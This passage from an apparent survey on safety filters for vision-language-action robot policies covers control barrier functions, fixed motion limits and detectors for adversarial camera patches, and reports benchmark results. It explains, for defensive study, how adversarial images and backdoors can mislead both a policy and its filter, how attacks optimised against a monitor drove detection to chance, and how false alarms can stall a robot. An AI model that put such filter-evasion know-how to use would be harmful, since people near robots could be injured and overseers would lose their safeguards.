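The 100% result depends on strong assumptions. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the rule if it moves exactly as simulated and if the backup policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position. Their software also has access to the robot's position, the floor plan and the forbidden regions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, says that guarantees from this whole family of methods cover only the constraint the developer has written down and the interface through which the software applies it.

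Suppose the robot's software estimates that the robot is 25 cm from the bedroom, but the estimate is off by 30 cm and the robot is already 5 cm inside. The software allows a normal step of 20 cm because this should leave 5 cm to spare, and the robot ends up 25 cm inside the bedroom.

A safety margin helps if the developer knows how large the error can be. With a margin of 30 cm, the robot would have stopped outside the bedroom. But the same margin would narrow a 1 m corridor between two forbidden regions to 40 cm.

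If the robot estimates its position from the same camera that the attacker manipulates, the attack may corrupt both the model's prediction and the check. If a robot arm is bolted down, sensors in its joints can provide the position of its hand without a camera. A rule about the hand's position is therefore harder to undermine than a rule about its distance from a person, because the robot usually has to detect the person in an image.

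Such rules are also harder to apply to an arm. The navigation models choose among a handful of actions, so the software can simulate every one, but OpenVLA's x, y and z tokens alone allow $256^3$, or about 17 million, combinations.

Some rules are simple enough to check one token at a time. If the hand is 50 mm from the edge of its permitted area and the bins for x range from −80 to 80 mm, the software can mask bins 208 to 255, which would move the hand past the edge. A forbidden box in the middle of the workspace is harder to enforce, because whether a movement in x is safe depends on y and z. The software could wait until the last of the three tokens to apply the rule, but by then every choice might lead into the box.

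With FAST, each token affects the whole action chunk, so the software generally can't check the path until it has decoded all the tokens. Flow-matching models have no action tokens to mask. In both cases, the software has to check the complete motion the model outputs.

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by giving the model the rule as an additional input. They trained the flow-matching model π0.5 to follow both a plain-language instruction and a temporal-logic rule. In simulated drone flights, the share that satisfied the rule rose by 25 to 41 percentage points, while task success fell by at most 1.8 points. This method reduces task success much less than the masks did for SPOC, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's actions will satisfy the rule. Because the same network processes the rule and the camera image, an adversarial image that changes the network's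 output could also stop it from following the rule.

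## Checking and limiting motion before it is executed

Software can check the complete motion after the policy chooses it and before the motors carry it out. This works for flow-matching models as well as token-based ones, and it treats a dangerous movement the same way whether a patch, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake produced it. But the check usually doesn't compare the motion with the instruction, so a motion that carries a bowl to the wrong place by a safe route will pass.

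### Fixed limits

The simplest checks are fixed limits on the arm's position, speed, acceleration and force.

| Limit on | Attacks it blunts | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Forced movements out of the permitted area | Collisions inside the area |
| Speed | Extreme action tokens, whose impacts become weaker | Slow drift, pressing, an early release |
| Acceleration | Single wrong commands and sudden reversals | The same wrong command repeated over several steps |
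| Contact force | Pressing on a person or object while nearly still | The first impact, dropped objects |

A frozen arm satisfies all four limits, and so does one that follows a misspelled instruction to the wrong goal.

The first three limits need only the joint sensors, so a manipulated camera image can't loosen them. Only a force limit catches a blocked arm that keeps pressing, but it must allow enough force for tasks such as pulling open a stiff drawer.

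An acceleration limit works best against isolated errors. Suppose an arm moves forward at 0.4 m/s, receives 20 commands per second and may change its speed by at most 10 m/s², or 0.5 m/s per command. One corrupted token changes the next command to 1.0 m/s backward, which would move the arm 50 mm before the following command. The limit reduces the backward speed to 0.1 m/s and the movement to 5 mm, and the next correct command restores the forward speed. But if the attacker corrupts three commands in a row, the arm reaches the full 1.0 m/s backward.

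Limiting a robot's motion can also make it fail more often at its task. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed rule that clips and smooths the movements of π0. On undisturbed LIBERO tasks, the rule lowered the success rate from 93.0% to 82.2%. When they pasted a pattern over part of the camera images, the robot completed 30.9% of tasks with the rule and 49.3% without it. The rule probably removed quick corrections along with the errors. They tested only one rule at one setting, so a looser rule might reduce success much less, and they didn't measure whether clipping the movements made collisions milder.

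### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is the same in open space as it is 1 cm from a wall. A control barrier function instead ties the permitted motion to the remaining distance. The developer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, so the safe set is

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

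To keep the robot inside this set, the filter requires at every moment that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. To see why this is enough, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and take the derivative:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\alpha t}\right) = (\dot h + \alpha h)\,e^{\alpha t} \ge 0.$$

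The product never falls, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. A robot that starts with a positive margin therefore keeps one.

Many actions may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's own action $u_{\text{policy}}$:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

If the policy's action already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

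### An arm approaching a wall

Let $h$ be the distance between the hand and a wall, and $v$ the speed toward the wall. Then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha h$. The smallest change that satisfies it is to execute the lower of the two speeds:

$$v = \min(v_{\text{policy}},\, \alpha h).$$

If $\alpha = 10$ per second and an arm receives 20 commands per second, the hand may cover at most half of the remaining distance in one control period. An attack makes the policy repeatedly command the largest step, 50 mm.

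| Distance before the step | Commanded step | Largest step allowed | Distance after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm | 150 mm |
| 150 mm | 50 mm | 75 mm | 100 mm |
| 100 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| 50 mm | 50 mm | 25 mm | 25 mm |
| 25 mm | 50 mm | 12.5 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 12.5 mm | 50 mm | 6.25 mm | 6.25 mm |

The filter slows the hand over the last 10 cm so that it never reaches the wall, which it would otherwise reach at 1.0 m/s on the fourth step. The filter doesn't limit movement along the wall. If the hand is 50 mm from the wall and the policy commands 50 mm toward it and 30 mm sideways, the filter cuts the movement toward the wall to 25 mm and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

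The calculation assumes that the arm follows every command exactly. An arm that moves at $v = \alpha h$ has to brake at $\alpha v$, which is 10 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. If it could brake at only 2.5 m/s², it would need 20 cm to stop, but the filter intervenes only 10 cm from the wall, so the hand would hit the wall at about 0.7 m/s. An acceleration limit that is too strict can therefore keep a barrier filter from preventing a collision. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and brake more gently, but it also slows the arm whenever it works near an obstacle.

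### VLSA

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) applies such a filter, called AEGIS, to the actions from π0.5. AEGIS first has to find the obstacle, so a vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector draws a box around that object, and depth measurements inside the box give a cloud of 3D points. The software encloses the points in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another, and uses the distance between the two as $h$. The filter's own calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

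SafeLIBERO, built to test the filter, adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or directly in the arm's path. π0.5 avoided collisions in only 17.1% of episodes without the filter and 68.9% with it. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because collisions had often ruined the task, for instance by knocking an obstacle over so that it hid the target. When the arm moved without rotating its hand, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

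On the suite of long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% when the hand could rotate. Avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the training data. At those heights, Hu and colleagues saw the policy behave erratically and fail to return to its task.

The filter also comes with a proof that the hand will never touch the obstacle, provided the two ellipsoids enclose the hand and the obstacle. In practice, collisions still occurred when this condition failed because the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the software misplaced the obstacle or made it too small. The filter guards only the hand, so the forearm can still hit something.

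### Checking a whole chunk

AEGIS corrects one action at a time, so it reacts late. English, Zheng and Ewetz (July 2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, check all ten actions of a chunk while π0.5 is still generating them. After each denoising step, their software adds up the planned movements to predict the hand's path and requires

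$$h_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1}$$

for every action $j$. This is the barrier condition for separate time steps. In the wall example $\gamma$ is 0.5, while English and colleagues use 0.9, which lets the hand use up 90% of its margin in one step. If the path breaks the rule, the software makes the smallest correction to the whole chunk, and the next denoising step continues from there. The arm can begin to swerve while the obstacle is still some distance away.

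On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS, and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 68.1%. On long tasks, its success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS.

The comparison favors the new method because it takes the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. The new method also seems to have had more time. On one task from the Object suite, its episodes lasted 484 steps on average, but Hu and colleagues ended theirs after 300. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the whole chunk.

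### Moving hazards

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of an episode. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, September 2026) extends AEGIS by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracking the hazard's movement in the camera image every five steps. The hazard stood still in one of the six test conditions and moved at 50 mm/s in the other five.

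In *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026), Park, Zhang and colleagues track every object in the scene at every step. They test their filter, KNOWS, with an obstacle that crosses the workspace in 1.5 seconds, and compare it with a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table shows percentages of episodes.

| Test | Filter | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
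|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hazard conditions | None | 65.6 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| Six hazard conditions | AEGIS | 35.7 | 62.6 | 44.9 |
| Six hazard conditions | Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.3 | 61.4 | 50.4 |
| Crossing obstacle | None | 76.3 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| Crossing obstacle | Position fixed at the start | 70.8 | 63.5 | 25.5 |
| Crossing obstacle | KNOWS | 26.9 | 69.1 | 55.8 |

A filter that uses an outdated position is almost useless against a crossing obstacle. When the obstacles stood still, collisions occurred in about 27% of episodes with KNOWS and 21% with the filter that had exact positions.

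Agarwal counts a collision whenever the hazard moves more than 1 mm, so many of the remaining collisions are light touches or involve no contact with the robot. When only recorded contacts are counted, the rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without.

### When the filter uses the attacked camera

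None of these studies tested a filter with a manipulated camera image. A barrier filter should block an attacked policy's movements as reliably as any others if it has the obstacle's correct position. But these filters find obstacles with cameras, and the attacker may control what they record.

In the wall example, suppose the filter places the wall 50 mm too far away. When the hand is 50 mm from the wall, the filter calculates with 100 mm and allows the full step, so the hand reaches the wall at 1.0 m/s. Agarwal measured in simulation how much such errors reduced the filter's protection. Shifting the hazard's ellipsoid by 25 mm removed 8% of the filter's benefit, and shifting it by 50 mm removed 27%. Moving the hazard itself 50 mm from its recorded position removed 72%. The typical error without any attack was about 21 mm, so an attacker who adds a few centimeters could do considerable damage.

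A patch made to mislead the policy may not mislead the filter, because AEGIS detects obstacles with different networks than the policy uses, and patches transfer poorly between models. However, a laser that blinds a camera they share would affect both.

KNOWS is more exposed to attack because it uses information from inside the policy. It treats the object the policy attends to as the robot's target and exempts that object from the obstacle list. If an adversarial image shifted the policy's attention to a glass, the filter could stop treating the glass as an obstacle just as the arm began to reach for it. When no object stands out clearly, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle, which would help against an attack that only scatters the policy's attention.

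A depth sensor offers some protection, since a flat printed patch barely changes the distances it measures. But AEGIS uses depth only inside the box that the detector has drawn on the color image, so if the box is misplaced, AEGIS accurately measures the distance to the wrong object. If the software instead treated every measured surface as an obstacle, the robot couldn't pick up the cup. The filter has to interpret the scene to tell the cup from the glass beside it, and an image attack can corrupt that interpretation.

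### Safe but stuck

In the wall example, the filter prevents the collision but doesn't help the arm get around the wall. If the policy keeps commanding movement into the wall, the hand creeps toward it until time runs out. Park, Hong and colleagues describe this weakness in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026). The safe action closest to the policy's may not be one from which the policy can continue its task, and repeated corrections may hold the arm at the edge of an obstacle without leading it around.

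Their method uses the action chunk to predict the path. If an obstacle blocks it, the software draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with a point where the detour begins, one where it ends and one where the arm rejoins its original path. It picks a route by clearance, progress, length and deviation from the original path. The filter then minimizes

$$\|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|u - u_{\text{route}}\|^2$$

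In this slightly simplified formula, $u_{\text{route}}$ points to the next point on the route and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it pulls. The barrier condition still applies, so the route can't lead the hand into the obstacle.

On SafeLIBERO, the method completed 49.7% of tasks without a collision, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. With 320 episodes per method, the difference is 8 episodes, which could easily be chance. The method did better than AEGIS on the Object suite (55.0% compared with 41.3%) but worse on the Goal suite (67.5% compared with 73.8%). It addresses a real problem, but these results are weak evidence that it solves it.

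Agarwal's results on stationary hazards suggest how common the problem is. Episodes that ended with neither a collision nor success rose from 1.5% with no filter to 21.9% with five ellipsoids. The overall success rate stayed at about 60%, so most of the increase came from failures that no longer involved a collision, not from tasks the filter ruined.

Policies can also get stuck even when no filter is used. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and found that many failures involved no collision. The arms stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth or moved into postures they couldn't get out of.

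An attacker can still exploit a filter that stalls the robot. An image that steers the arm toward an obstacle would no longer cause a crash, but it could keep the robot from finishing its work.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

A detector is meant to identify the attack itself. In November 2026, Wang, Xu and Li proposed one in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. It uses the arm's joint sensors, which measure the arm's actual position and which an attacker can't alter with a patch.

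From the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's position, the software calculates which parts of the image should show the robot. It then examines the features that the policy's vision encoder computes for each part and measures whether they resemble the robot or the background. This gives every part $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, which is large where the features look like a robot. With $d_k$ as the distance from part $k$ to the nearest place where the robot should appear, the inconsistency is

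$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}.$$

Normally the robot-like features lie where the joints place the arm, and $D$ is small. Several well-known patches produce robot-like features at their own location, as if a second arm were in the scene. This supports the earlier suspicion that some patches work partly by looking like a robot arm. Other patches suppress the features of the real arm.

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software identifies the image regions that contribute most to $D$ and makes the encoder ignore them while the robot keeps working. The table shows the percentage of LIBERO tasks completed, averaged over the four suites.

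| Attack | OpenVLA, no defense | OpenVLA, defense | π0, no defense | π0, defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Farthest bound | 0 | 64.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Opposite direction | 4.8 | 61.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Vision encoder | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| VLA-Hijack (suppresses the real arm) | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Picture of a second arm | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

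A real robot arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view. With the defense, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked trials.

These are the best recovery results for any of the patches described so far, but the method needs a calibrated camera and joint readings that the attacker can't falsify. Wang, Xu and Li point out that an attack on how the model perceives an object, such as the cup, can leave the robot's own appearance intact and escape detection. Misspelled instructions and many backdoors can probably escape detection for the same reason.

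### Comparing movement and timing

Yu and colleagues' ActFovea checks whether the images are up to date and whether they change as expected from the robot's joints and recent actions. It then tries to repair any problem it finds. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks that π0 completed.

| Disturbance | No protection | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Pattern over part of the images | 49.3 | 90.3 |
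| Images three frames late | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Smooth drift within action chunks | 83.1 | 90.1 |

These disturbances follow fixed rules, and nobody optimized them against the model. The repair of the first one also depends on the pattern being partly transparent. If $P$ is the disturbed part of the image, $Q$ the pattern and $a$ its opacity, ActFovea reconstructs the original as

$$X = \frac{P - a\,Q}{1 - a}.$$

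A printed sticker is opaque, so $a = 1$ and the formula divides by zero. The camera can't see what is behind the sticker, so that part of the scene can't be recovered from the frame. ActFovea also needs a clean image from before the disturbance began, which it wouldn't have if the sticker was there from the start.

In a fourth test, the policy repeatedly received the same old frame. ActFovea can't repair this, so it stops the arm instead. It did so in all 2,000 episodes, two small actions after detecting the problem. Without this safeguard, the robot took about 259 further actions based on the old frame.

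Freezing attacks are harder to detect by comparing the arm's movement with movement in the camera image, because the two agree when both are still. ActFovea's other checks, such as those for timestamps and repeated frames, could reveal a replayed image, but not a printed patch in a live image that makes the policy output no-ops.

Attackers can also optimize against the monitor itself. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026), such attacks reduced a check that compares a model's written plan with its actions from near-perfect detection to chance. However, patches that evaded the detector of Wang, Xu and Li lost most of their effect.

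### When every alarm stops the robot

If every alarm stops the robot, an attacker can stop it by setting off the alarm, without controlling the policy. One of the simpler methods Yu and colleagues tested for comparison holds the arm still whenever the images are old or repeated, and lets it continue once fresh ones arrive. This method did no harm in undisturbed operation. But when all images arrived three frames late, the alarm never cleared, and the robot completed 0% of its tasks, compared with 76.2% with no protection.

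The damage depends on how long each stop lasts. Suppose an attacker triggers one alarm every ten minutes. If the robot resumes by itself after two seconds, it loses 0.3% of its working time. If someone has to reset it and that takes five minutes, it loses half. An attacker can exploit a language-model planner in the same way with false spoken warnings.

Ordinary false alarms matter too. A detector that checks six images per second and wrongly flags 1% of them raises a false alarm roughly every 17 seconds. If each one stopped the arm, the robot would be unusable. The detector of Wang, Xu and Li can tolerate some false alarms because each one only makes the policy ignore part of one image. Adding the detector did not change task success without an attack.

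### Choosing a fallback

A robot can respond to an alarm in several ways, and the right response depends on what the arm is doing and which information is in doubt.

| Response | When it suits | When it can do harm | Cost of repeated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The image is doubtful and the way is clear | The arm is already pressing on someone | Tasks take longer |
| Hold position | The images are stale or the gripper is loaded | A hand is trapped under the arm | The task waits until the alarm clears |
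| Retreat | The arm is pressing on something | Someone has moved behind the arm | The arm also has to make its way back |
| Stop until a manual reset | A person is in the danger zone | The robot needs power to balance or hold its load | The robot stands idle until someone comes |
| Call a person | The sensors contradict each other | The danger leaves only seconds to react | People start to ignore the calls |

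Slowing down keeps the robot useful and reduces the energy of any impact. It also gives the policy more new images per centimeter of movement, but this helps only if the images are good. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that shortens every action chunk so that the policy replans more often. When the actions were corrupted, the rule raised success from 83.1% to 89.9%, almost as high as with ActFovea. When the images carried the pasted pattern, success fell from 49.3% to 32.4%, presumably because the policy used the bad images more often. The replanning rate should therefore depend on the suspected fault, increasing for corrupted actions and decreasing for corrupted images.

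Holding position works best if the gripper keeps its last command, as it does in ActFovea. ActFovea may also move the arm back slightly once before holding, which could relieve some pressure if the arm is pushing against something. A retreat is usually safest along the path the arm has just traveled, since that space was free a moment ago. A long retreat with stale images is risky because the robot can't see whether the path is still free.

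A person can judge things that the robot's sensors can't determine, such as whether a sticker on the table belongs there. But people take seconds or minutes to respond, and the robot needs a safe state in which to wait, so it should slow down or hold its position before calling someone.

The filter also needs a fallback, because sometimes no action satisfies its condition, for example when a hazard moves toward the arm faster than the arm can back away. Agarwal's program then executes the policy's original action, so an attacker who can cause this situation could get a dangerous command past the filter. KNOWS instead commands zero movement, which blocks the dangerous command but lets the attacker stop the robot. Zero movement may also be unsafe if the hazard is a person's hand moving toward a knife in the gripper.

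Developers could match the robot's response to the strength of the evidence. A single doubtful image would only slow the arm. Several in a row would make it hold its position, and it would resume automatically once the images were consistent again. Only signals that are hard to fake, such as a person crossing a light curtain, would trigger a stop that needs a manual reset. An attacker could still slow the robot for as long as the attack lasted.

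### A safety controller with its own sensors

An industrial robot's safety controller monitors the joints with its own sensors and may also use a scanner or light curtain, so an adversarial patch in front of the policy's camera doesn't affect the controller's signals. If the controller enforces a speed limit, an attacker who fully controls the policy still can't make the arm hit someone at full speed, though a slow arm holding a knife can still injure them.

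An attacker can also use the safety controller to cause a denial of service, because each time the attacked policy exceeds a safety limit, the controller may trigger a protective stop. A developer can make this less likely by adding an ordinary software limit just inside the safety limit. With a software limit of 200 mm/s and a safety limit of 250 mm/s, an attack that forces the maximum step would move the arm at 200 mm/s without triggering a protective stop. The software limit doesn't need to be as reliable as the safety limit, because the safety controller takes over if the software limit fails.

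A safety controller can slow or stop the arm, but even a perfect one can't resume the task, because it has no information about the instruction and can't choose the next useful movement. The robot can finish its task only if the policy receives a clean image again, or if a person or a second policy unaffected by the attack takes over.
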